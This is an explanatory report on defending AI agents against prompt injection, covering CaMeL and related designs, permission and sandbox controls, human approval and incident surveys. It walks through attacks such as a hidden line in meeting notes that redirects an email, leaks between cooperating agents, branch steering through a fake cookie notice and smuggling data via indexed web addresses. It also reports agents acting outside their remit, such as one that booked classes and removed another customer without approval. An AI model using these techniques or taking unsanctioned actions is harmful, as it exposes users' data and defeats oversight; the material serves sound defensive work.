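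- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a named slot, such as `$VAR$`, and ordinary software fills in the value when a tool needs it. The privileged model can therefore order an email to the address in `$VAR$` without ever processing the address. It cannot read a customer's complaint and work out a suitable remedy.
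- **Code then execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models. A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle more than a fixed list of steps. Injected text can still alter the data passing through the program, but not the program itself. The agent cannot do a task whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as following the set-up instructions on a web page.
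- **Context minimisation.** The system deletes text from the context window once it has served its purpose. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database query and delete the message before writing the reply. An instruction in the message to offer a huge discount then cannot influence the reply. A reasonable request in the same message, such as to explain the offer in simple language, would also be lost.

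A pattern limits an agent to certain actions, but those actions may still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, an email assistant with a fixed plan could hide confidential information in a reply with characters that are invisible on screen.

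The patterns also don't prevent every harm. Map-reduce and dual LLM both suit a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, because they keep one candidate's hidden text from affecting another candidate's score, but neither stops candidates from raising their own scores with hidden text.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, the best-known code-then-execute design. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw they found in his pattern. The privileged model never reads the attacker's text, but it relies on values from the quarantined model, which does. If the plan is to email a document to Bob, the quarantined model can supply the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent will send the document to the attacker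 while following its plan exactly.

CaMeL addresses this with three components, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe in detail:

1. **The privileged model** receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language. It never reads the emails, files or web pages that the program will process.
2. **The quarantined model** extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it. It has no tools and has to return its answer in a set form, such as an email address.
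3. **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program. It tags each value with its sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may see it. It also keeps track of which values were used to produce others. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the call and the tags and either allows or denies the action.

The separation can also improve privacy. Willison points out that extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could run on the user's computer. The company that supplies the larger, privileged model would then receive the request but not the user's files.

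### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
name     = quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
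document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes has added a hidden line. It gives the attacker's address as Bob's and instructs any AI system to also send every file in the user's folder to that address.

1. The privileged model wrote the program without reading the notes, so the hidden line cannot add a step that sends the other files.
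2. The quarantined model reads the hidden line and may obey it. The most it can do is return the attacker's address, because it has no tools and the program expects an address.
3. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the notes. It tags the document with the people who may read it.
4. Before the email goes out, the policy checks whether the recipient may read the document. The attacker may not, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the user to approve it.

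Rephrasing the hidden line, however many times, would not help the attacker, because the policy never processes its wording.

Bob's real address would also have come from the notes, so it would have the same source tag as the attacker's. A policy that required approval for every address from the notes would interrupt the user even when nobody had tampered with the notes. In Willison's version, the agent can write to known, trusted addresses without asking, and the user has to approve any others.

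The request can still go wrong if the policy allows any address within the company, because an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account can then receive the document. A policy can also check the wrong thing. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives evidence from its tests that a policy that examines only the destination can approve a message containing a secret.

The hidden line might also leave Bob's address unchanged but name the wrong document, such as a spreadsheet of salaries. The policy would stop the email if Bob is not allowed to read the spreadsheet. If he is, the agent will send it, since only the notes record which document he asked for. Finally, the user may approve the attacker's address without looking closely, especially after a day of similar approval requests.

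### What the protection costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's original results. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a task that cost 10 cents without CaMeL would cost about 28 cents with it.

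Other tests found a much greater loss of usefulness. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL's published figures for GPT-4o with their own run of an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared an adapted version of CaMeL with a rival design.

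| Source of the figures | Tasks CaMeL completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Original results, from Narisetty and colleagues | 77% | 84% for an undefended agent |
| GPT-4o, from Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 53.6% | 83.0% for an undefended agent |
| GPT-5.2 on banking tasks, from Garby and colleagues | 37.5% | 66.7% for CaMeL with its policies off |
| Adapted version, from *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 60.8% for the SecureClaw system |

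No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the GPT-4o figures, the banking tests with policies on or the *SecureClaw* test, although some of Garby and colleagues' runs did not finish. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment described in a document, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the quoted text as a successful attack. The models and set-ups differed, so the table does not give a single measure of the protection's drawbacks, but the banking result shows that turning the policies on can nearly halve the number of tasks CaMeL completes. Some of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on its contents, which is what the policies are meant to prevent.

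Under attack, however, CaMeL completed 54.5% of tasks with GPT-4o, slightly more than the undefended agent's 50.0%, because the attacks did not divert it from the user's task.

AgentDojo probably makes fixed plans look more useful than they are. *Trident* (2026) notes that only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on data the agent has to read first. *Trident*'s own benchmark has 45 tasks, and 43 of them leave at least part of the plan to untrusted content. An agent that mainly responds to incoming messages would face many more such tasks than AgentDojo contains.

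The benchmark is also too easy to show how secure CaMeL is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool's output. It also stopped every attack on AgentDojo and completed 74.1% of tasks. But 16.3% of attacks got past it on another benchmark, and because it is probabilistic, it offers no guarantee. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. Separating the models is normally enough to defeat these attacks, so only 47 combinations test the policies. The argument for CaMeL therefore depends more on how it works than on its benchmark scores.

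### Problems and successors in 2026

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent searched a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to Julie on Slack. An instruction planted in the database led the third agent to email the summary to an outside address as well.

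The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the attacker's instruction and wrote a program with an extra step. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies to test the separation alone. With the policies on, a rule about recipients might have stopped the email.

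One defense for multi-agent systems passes trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL independently, and 0.0% with this defense. The defense made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was smaller with more capable models.

The interpreter can also fail to tag a variable that reveals a secret. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and the interpreter doesn't tag `rich` as secret, even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. A later step can then send an email that depends on `rich`.

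Another leak occurs when CaMeL retries a failed program, because the retry happens outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks the data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. An attacker who controls only the meeting notes does not write the program, so they could exploit either leak only if the program happened to have the right structure. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers had themselves demonstrated two other similar leaks.

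Another weakness is that CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL could run a long investigation and detect only at the last step that the program never requests approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and can repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

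Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance for everything the screen might show. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The agent retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

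An attacker could not add a step to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a plan may include closing any cookie notice that appears. If an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the quarantined model may return the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but it can't check a click in the same way because a point on the screen has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues' extra defences, such as having a second model verify the position, are probabilistic.

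*INFUSE* adapted CaMeL's idea into a check on shell commands and found almost no change in how often attacks succeeded, but it does not extend that conclusion to the full CaMeL system.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that these designs have mostly been tested against fixed attacks, the same weak kind of test that once made filters and training look reliable. They ran an adaptive attack against Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permission rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the rate was lower still, at 2.6%, under the adaptive attack. That low figure may be partly due to a weak attack, since disguising the injected instruction as routine may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. The test used one small model and one kind of adaptive attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

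### What "provable" means here

Researchers describe some of these designs as provably secure. The proof covers which actions a system can take and where data can go, whatever an attacker writes, but not whether an answer is true or whether the agent has sent the right document. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent harm done through text alone, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document.

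CaMeL's designers did not formally prove that its tracking works, but they called for such a proof. Garby and colleagues provided one for a different system, LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to verify that secret data cannot influence public output in any program in the language. The theorem still allows a small leak if a secret affects whether a program finishes.

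Guarantees of this kind depend on several assumptions:

- **The user's request is safe.** If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the privileged model reads it.
- **The tool descriptions are safe.** The privileged model needs them to write a program, so a poisoned description from an MCP server would reach the model that the design is meant to protect.
- **The tags are right.** Someone has to decide which sources are untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that in one related system, FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted.
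- **The policy matches what the owner wants.** The interpreter will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one.
- **Nothing bypasses the tracking.** The request to the messaging agent and CaMeL's retries both did.

The privileged model can also write a program that undoes the separation. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With CaMeL's policies off, the privileged model twice wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which let an attacker who controlled the file choose the agent's actions.

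LLMbda allows exceptions but makes them visible. The privileged model can mark in advance that a program may use a particular untrusted value, which is called endorsement. With endorsement, an LLMbda agent using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. Garby and colleagues tested only 16 tasks, so the margin of error is wide.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Data tracking correctly identified the file as the source of the payment details, but the user had told the agent to use them. Tracking could stop this attack only by blocking payments based on files, which would also prevent the agent from paying real bills.

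### Letting privileges drop

Developers have to build CaMeL, and Willison regrets that neither it nor the six patterns help end users. Two simpler rules require only a list of what an agent reads and what it can do. An organisation can therefore also apply them to an agent it has bought, if it can change the agent's access.

The first is a rule of thumb that David C passes on, which says that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If several people wrote the text, applying the lowest of their privileges is safest.

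The idea has a precedent in a security model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. In one version of it, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level and can no longer change anything at a higher level. Ordinary code can enforce a rule like this by removing tools from the agent as soon as it opens an untrusted source.

The rule is coarser than CaMeL because it restricts the whole agent instead of tracking each value. If outsiders can edit the meeting notes, an agent that reads them loses access to the user's documents and cannot send Bob anything, even when the notes are genuine. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with coarse tracking. After an agent reads an untrusted document, the system may block an action even if every detail of it came from the user.

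The privilege-drop rule also prevents agents from doing some of the jobs people most want them to do. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and, if it is a meeting request, adding an appointment to the calendar. Under the rule, the agent can do this only if the owner would let the sender edit the calendar directly.

### Never combining all three conditions unsupervised

The other rule, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design limit. In a session, an agent may have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Because the third ability includes changing things, the rule also covers deletion,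 which doesn't require outside communication.

Meta gives three examples of agents that follow the rule:

| Agent | What it can do freely | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the customer's private details | Booking or paying without confirmation, and opening web addresses it has made up itself |
| Research assistant | Read any website and send it requests or forms | The user's saved logins and most private information |
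| Internal coding agent | Use and change some of the company's live systems | Text from authors the company does not trust |

An agent can switch between combinations during a session if it does so in a safe order. It might search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before opening the company's internal systems. Any injected text from the web would still be in its context window but could not cause a leak.

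The limit applies within a session, so an attacker can get around it by planting a note in the agent's memory, unless the designer treats that memory as untrusted input.

Meta does not claim that the rule prevents every harm. An agent with only two of the properties can still give a false answer, and a supervisor can approve a harmful action without reading it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests the restriction particularly for higher-risk uses. The restriction is least suited to agents that work in the background, where Meta acknowledges that asking a person to approve each action may be disruptive or ineffective.

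## Identity, permissions, isolation and human approval

A limit such as Meta's Rule of Two works only if software outside the model enforces it whenever the agent calls a tool. That software has to establish which agent is making the call, which user it is acting for, what permissions it has, and what it is trying to access. Companies already make similar checks on their staff, but they are harder to make on an agent because it acts on behalf of other people and chooses its next step based on text that strangers may have written.

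### The checks on one tool call

Suppose a customer logs in to a company's website and asks its support agent when an engineer will visit. The model outputs a call to look up the customer's account. In a well-protected system, the call then goes through these steps:

1. **Tool.** The harness checks that the look-up tool is on this agent's list and that the call has the right form, such as a single customer number.
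2. **Agent and user.** The harness attaches the agent's identity and the customer's. It takes the customer's identity from the login session, because injected text could change a name that the model supplied.
3. **Right.** A policy service decides whether this agent may read this record for this customer. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend a central service that makes this decision for every request.
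4. **Approval.** If the company has listed the action as a serious one, the call waits for a person. A look-up goes straight through.
5. **Credential.** A proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, adds a credential that works for a few minutes and only for the account service.
6. **Destination.** The network rules let the request go to the account service and nowhere else.
7. **Execution.** The account service verifies the credential and returns one record.

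The right in step 3 should cover only what both the agent and the user may do. The agent may read any customer's account, but the customer may see only one, so this call can reach only that one. The same rule would have stopped the patching agent in the agencies' guidance from deleting firewall logs, because the insider who asked had no right to delete them.

The rule does much less against indirect prompt injection. If hidden text in an email leads an agent to forward a contract, the request passes the checks because a genuine agent is acting for a genuine user who is entitled to read and send the contract. None of the seven steps records that the instruction came from the email, which would require data tracking of the kind CaMeL uses. The checks still limit what the attacker can reach.

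### An identity for each agent

The quickest way to connect an agent to company systems is to let it use an employee's account, or to give several agents the same key. With an employee's account, the agent can do everything the employee can, and the logs record its actions as the employee's. The company also cannot revoke the agent's access without also revoking the employee's. With a shared key, an attacker who steals it can pose as any of the agents, and investigators cannot tell which agent made a given call.

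ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A registry lists every authorised agent and its role, and other systems refuse any agent or key that is missing from it. Comparing the registry with the agents running can reveal an agent that somebody set up without permission. Both ends of each connection should also verify each other's identity so that an agent does not send data to an impostor.

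In August 2026, the NCSC recommended giving each agent a unique identity, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It also encouraged organisations to make their agents easy for outsiders to identify, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages, so that a website owner could find out whose agent was causing trouble.

Identity becomes more complicated when agents create subagents. The joint guidance says that agents must not change their own privileges, and that delegated rights should have an expiry time and a record of who granted them. The Frontier Model Forum objects that OAuth 2.0 assumes a single party. That objection applies here because the customer's call already involves two parties, the agent and the customer, and a subagent would add a third.

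Proof of identity also doesn't show whether an agent has been misled. ASD's ACSC suggests that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. An agent misled by a malicious email would still pass, because prompt injection changes the text in its context window, not its code.

### Credentials that expire

The NCSC counts everything that gives an agent access to a system as part of the agent's "blast radius", the damage it could do if it malfunctioned or an attacker took it over. That includes API keys, OAuth grants and logged-in sessions. Narrow, short-lived credentials limit what a thief can reach and for how long.

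The attacks on software builds show that short-lived credentials help against thieves who store or sell what they steal, but do little against an attacker who is already inside and acts at once. Cline's forgotten npm token would have been useless to the attacker if it had expired after an hour. But the Nx malware used a stolen login within 74 seconds, and the TanStack attackers stole a credential that was already short-lived.

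Another precaution is to keep credentials away from the agent. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests using proxies that add the credentials to requests, as in step 5 above. Injected text then cannot make the model reveal a key, because the key is neither in the context window nor on the agent's machine. An attacker who controls the agent's output can still send the kinds of requests the proxy accepts, but only while the agent is running.

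Some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent acts without any of the user's credentials. This suits an agent that compares prices but not one that has to check an order. The Forum also describes controls that let users grant one-time access to sensitive information through MCP, but cautions that their security depends on how carefully developers implement them.

### How a scheduling tool could reach billing

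The customer-support scenario in the joint guidance, which is hypothetical, involves a company that checks permissions too rarely:

1. The company deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and calls internal tools to fetch account information.
2. It adds a scheduling component from another supplier. Nobody reviews the component's privileges thoroughly, and the company grants broad access at start-up.
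3. An attacker compromises the component.
4. The agent continues to rely on permission decisions that it cached, or stored for reuse, when it started. The attacker can therefore call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time.
5. The company has not properly separated this agent from those that handle billing and refunds. The attacker moves on to them, obtains data and manipulates payments.

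Caching saves time, but a cached decision records only that access was acceptable when the agent started. A check at each call can reflect later changes, such as the closing of the customer's ticket. It also allows the company to withdraw access quickly. If the company discovered the compromise and removed the component's permissions, an agent using cached decisions might keep using the old permissions until somebody restarted it.

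Frequent checks are not enough if the permission is too broad. If a policy lets the scheduling component change accounts, an attacker acting through it will pass the check on every call. The company would also have to narrow the permission, perhaps to reading and moving appointments. Even then, the billing agents would need their own credentials and a rule that refuses refund requests from the support agent, since an attacker might find another way into it.

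Checking each call also adds a delay and makes every agent depend on the policy service. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. An agent that follows this advice will stop working when the policy service is down, but one that continues without the checks gives attackers a reason to disable the service.

### What isolation and allow lists still let through

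The NCSC advises organisations to run agents in a sandbox at all times, and it defines levels of isolation for both networks and computing. The four network levels range from unrestricted access to no outside access, where the model is hosted locally so that the agent can reach it. The computing levels range from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment where staff have already loaded the tools and information.

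Most office agents need some connections, so each restriction leaves something open.

| Control | What it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files and programs outside it | Damage to whatever is inside, and escape through a flaw in the sandbox |
| Network allow list | Sending data directly to an attacker's server | Data sent through an approved service that outsiders can also use |
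| Ban on opening unfamiliar web addresses | Hiding stolen data in a newly invented address | Signals sent by choosing among existing pages |
| Tool allow list | Calls to any other tool | Harmful use of an approved tool, or a tool that changes after approval |

A sandbox can work as designed and still permit harm if its boundary is too wide. In one test, an agent's unsanctioned activity reached GitHub. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, stressed that the agent had not escaped its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Agents can also escape. The NCSC warns that they may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation. Mascellino reports that it also advises separating the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model, so that a break-in at one does not immediately expose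 the others.

The NCSC advises denying all network connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. EchoLeak and the Claude Cowork flaw both got past allowlists of this kind. An allowlist that contains only domain names cannot distinguish the company's account on a service from an attacker's account on the same service. A proxy that parses requests to the service may be able to, and the NCSC suggests using such proxies to hold communications outside the agreed limits until a person approves them.

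The Forum describes a narrower defence against leaks through links, in which the system automatically opens only web addresses that are already publicly indexed. If injected text makes the model add a password to an address on the attacker's site, the resulting address is new, so the system blocks it. An attacker could try to get around this by having a page indexed for each letter of the alphabet and making the agent open them in an order that spells the password. This is slower and easier to spot, but every address passes the check.

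How much protection a list of allowed tools gives depends on what each tool can do. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to list the tools each agent needs, block the rest and specify how the agent may use each one. Specifying how a tool may be used matters most for general tools. Even a list with one entry gives little protection if that entry is a shell, as Cline's triage agent had, because a shell can run almost any program on the machine. ASD's ACSC adds that lists should name approved versions and be verified regularly, since an outdated list can give an agent access to resources or commands it was not meant to have.

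### Matching controls to autonomy

The NCSC published its interim advice, *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*, on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had sanctioned. It plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. The advice tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy a task needs and how much risk they will accept, and only then to choose controls. It distinguishes three arrangements:

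- **Human in the loop.** A person approves actions before they happen.
- **Human on the loop.** A person watches the agent and can intervene.
- **Human out of the loop.** The agent works without human review.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divides the range more finely by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can prevent only harm that develops slowly enough for them to step in. An agent can forward a contract in seconds, and nobody can recall it, so watching suits work that is slow or easy to undo. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants both human oversight and technical controls. It suggests that organisations might first run agents in office hours, when staff can watch, and extend this to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

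The advice also recommends telling the agent what it may do and when it must stop and ask. These instructions can be lost during a long task, because the harness may compress earlier text when the context window fills up, and the summary could omit a sentence forbidding contact with customers. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but warns organisations not to rely on prompts alone. A rule in the policy service cannot be lost this way because it is stored outside the context window.

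The joint guidance from May recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks. The August advice also covers agents that have access to live business systems and make decisions with little human involvement, so it is useful to organisations that go beyond the May guidance, though it does not make such use safe.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) followed in September with guidance on how the harness affects an agent's security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urged the use of harness controls. Judging by the headline, ASD's position is firmer than David C's, but both lead to the same design. Tool calls pass through the harness, so it can block one regardless of what led the model to make it.

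That protection fails if the agent can rewrite the harness. The malicious Codex file and MemoryTrap both relied on changes to an agent's settings. The settings and policies that restrict an agent should therefore be stored where the agent cannot change them, and ASD's ACSC recommends the same for the agent's logs. In November, ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* extended some of this advice to tests of agents' hacking abilities, in which developers may have switched off a model's own safeguards. It recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

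### When human approval works

In August 2026 an Australian user's AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system was meant to allow and removed another customer from a waiting list. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. No attacker was involved, but injected text could cause the same kind of action. ASD (2026) recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly when they involve other people's services.

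Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to describe. A user can delete a bad draft, so little is lost if nobody checks it first. ASD's ACSC and its partners list system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as actions that may need approval. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They say designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If the model decided, injected text could cause it to skip approval for a particular action.

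The person must also be able to tell what they are approving. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen chats were out of view in the confirmation box. Code should therefore build the description from the actual call, including the recipient in full and every attachment. An attacker who can mislead the model can also influence its summary. The code can add facts the person would not notice, such as a supplier's bank account that differs from the one on the last invoice. It must also confirm that a person clicked, which Claude for Chrome failed to do.

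Frequent requests undermine human approval. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and each request takes 20 seconds to check properly. That adds up to about 17 minutes a day and 12,500 requests over 250 working days. If one of them is malicious, the person has to approve 12,499 harmless requests and still notice it. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions, perhaps twice a day, the person could spend two minutes on each and still save time.

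The Forum warns that users may ignore approval requests or "passively click through" them, creating an illusion of oversight. The concern is plausible, but the Forum gives no approval rates to support it and calls for research into fatigue. It also says that reviewing every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel, and expects people to step in only for consequential, sensitive or uncertain actions while routine steps run on their own.

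ASD's ACSC proposes that several agents must agree on actions of moderate importance, and that a person must also approve the most serious ones. This reduces the number of approval requests, but agents that use the same model and read the same malicious document may all make the same mistake.

### Permissions for recurring work

Permissions are safest when they last only as long as a task requires them. The Forum calls this adaptive least privilege and lists it as an open research question, because much of an agent's value comes from recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

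If the calendar agent loses its access after each run, somebody has to restore it every morning, and people soon learn to approve a daily request without reading it. The system could instead renew the access automatically for five minutes at eight each morning. A credential stolen at noon would then be useless. But if a malicious email arrived overnight, the agent would still read it at eight, when it had access.

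A permanent but narrower permission protects better against that email. The agent could read the inbox and add entries to the user's own calendar, but could not send messages, invite others or delete anything. The email might still lead the agent to add a false appointment, and the user would have to answer invitations personally.

A designer can work out such a compromise for a calendar because the task is the same every day. A general assistant may get a different task each hour, so someone or something has to decide which permissions each task requires. Fixed rules will not anticipate every task, and a user who has to decide each time will tire of the requests. If the model decides after reading untrusted text, an attacker can influence the choice.

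## How organisations test, monitor and respond

An organisation can restrict only the agents it knows about, and many do not know about all of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) describes a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% had discovered unknown agents, and 41% had done so more than once.

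### Finding the agents and listing what they can do

The unknown agents were most often in internal automation and scripts (51%) and on LLM platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Others were in business software with built-in automation or in workflows that developers had built for themselves. To find them, an organisation can check which applications employees have connected to their mail and file accounts, who is paying model providers, and which machines send traffic to those providers. It can also ask staff, who will answer more honestly if they don't expect to be punished.

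*AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), calls the unapproved use of AI tools "shadow AI". Only 12 of the 77 people invited to take part in its public-sector survey replied. Of those, 11 (more than 90%) were concerned about shadow AI, and few of the respondents' organisations had monitoring designed for AI. With so few replies, the survey provides useful examples but does not measure the Irish public sector as a whole.

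Once an organisation has found an agent, it can record what the agent reads and does. For a mail assistant used by one employee, the entry might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who owns it, and who can stop it? | The sales manager owns it, and the IT duty desk can stop it |
| What can it read? | The employee's mailbox and a shared folder of contracts |
| Who can write what it reads? | Anyone who can email the employee |
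| What can it do? | Send email and save notes in its memory |
| What credentials does it hold? | One token for the mailbox and one for the folder |
| When will it be retired? | At the end of the trial, in March |

The first question reflects advice from the UK's NCSC, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that organisations should decide before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The third question is easy to leave out, but the answer shows whether strangers can supply text that the model reads.

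Each agent needs a retirement date because an abandoned agent may keep its access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that their agents were fully retired.

### What incident surveys can show

In the same survey, 65% reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Other surveys give very different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) puts the share at 47%. Zenity, which commissioned that survey, says it covered 445 professionals. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives a similar figure from the software company Gravitee. Kelly's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (2026) gives a much higher one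 from ServiceNow.

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025.

| Survey | Company behind it | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 418 professionals | Token Security | An incident related to AI agents | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 445 professionals | Zenity | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
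| Kelly, UK firms | ServiceNow | An "agentic security incident" | 88% |
| DIGIT, firms | Gravitee | An AI agent security incident | About half |
| DSIT and the Home Office, 2,112 UK businesses | None | Any cyber security breach or attack | 43% |

ServiceNow's 88% figure can hardly describe UK firms in general. In the government survey, only 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack of any kind, including phishing emails, and only 21% had adopted any AI tools. Even among large businesses, 69% had noticed a breach or attack and 45% had adopted AI tools. AI use has grown since then, but the 88% figure more likely reflects firms that already use agents heavily, a broad definition of an incident, or both.

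The 65% figure may include only events that did harm, because none of the respondents to the Alliance's survey said that their incidents had no material effect on the business. In the government survey, only 19% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported any negative outcome, and the median cost of the most disruptive breach or attack was £0. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the Alliance's survey and helped write the questions.

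Self-reported incidents are events that somebody noticed and considered incidents. They are not necessarily attacks, since an assistant emailing the wrong customer by mistake may also count. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA on agents exceeding their intended scope, which can easily happen without an attacker.

The surveys also miss incidents that nobody noticed. DSIT and the Home Office warn that their figures cover only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report. An organisation that improves its monitoring may therefore report more incidents while suffering fewer. Similarly, organisations that search for unknown agents find more of them. The Alliance sees a contradiction between the 82% who discovered unknown agents and the 68% who were confident that they could see their agents.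 However, some may have become confident because they had just searched.

Among UK businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to do so.

### Deciding which tasks to give an agent

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out most mail assistants, because nearly every work mailbox contains something confidential.

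Many organisations already go further than the agencies advise. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 228 professionals, in which most had agents active in core systems. Two thirds used agents to automate tasks, and half used them to write code. The Cloud Security Alliance says the identity security company Aembit paid for this survey. In the 418-person survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, while 13% ran agents fully autonomously. Human review makes riskier work safer, but the agencies advise against giving such work to agents at all.

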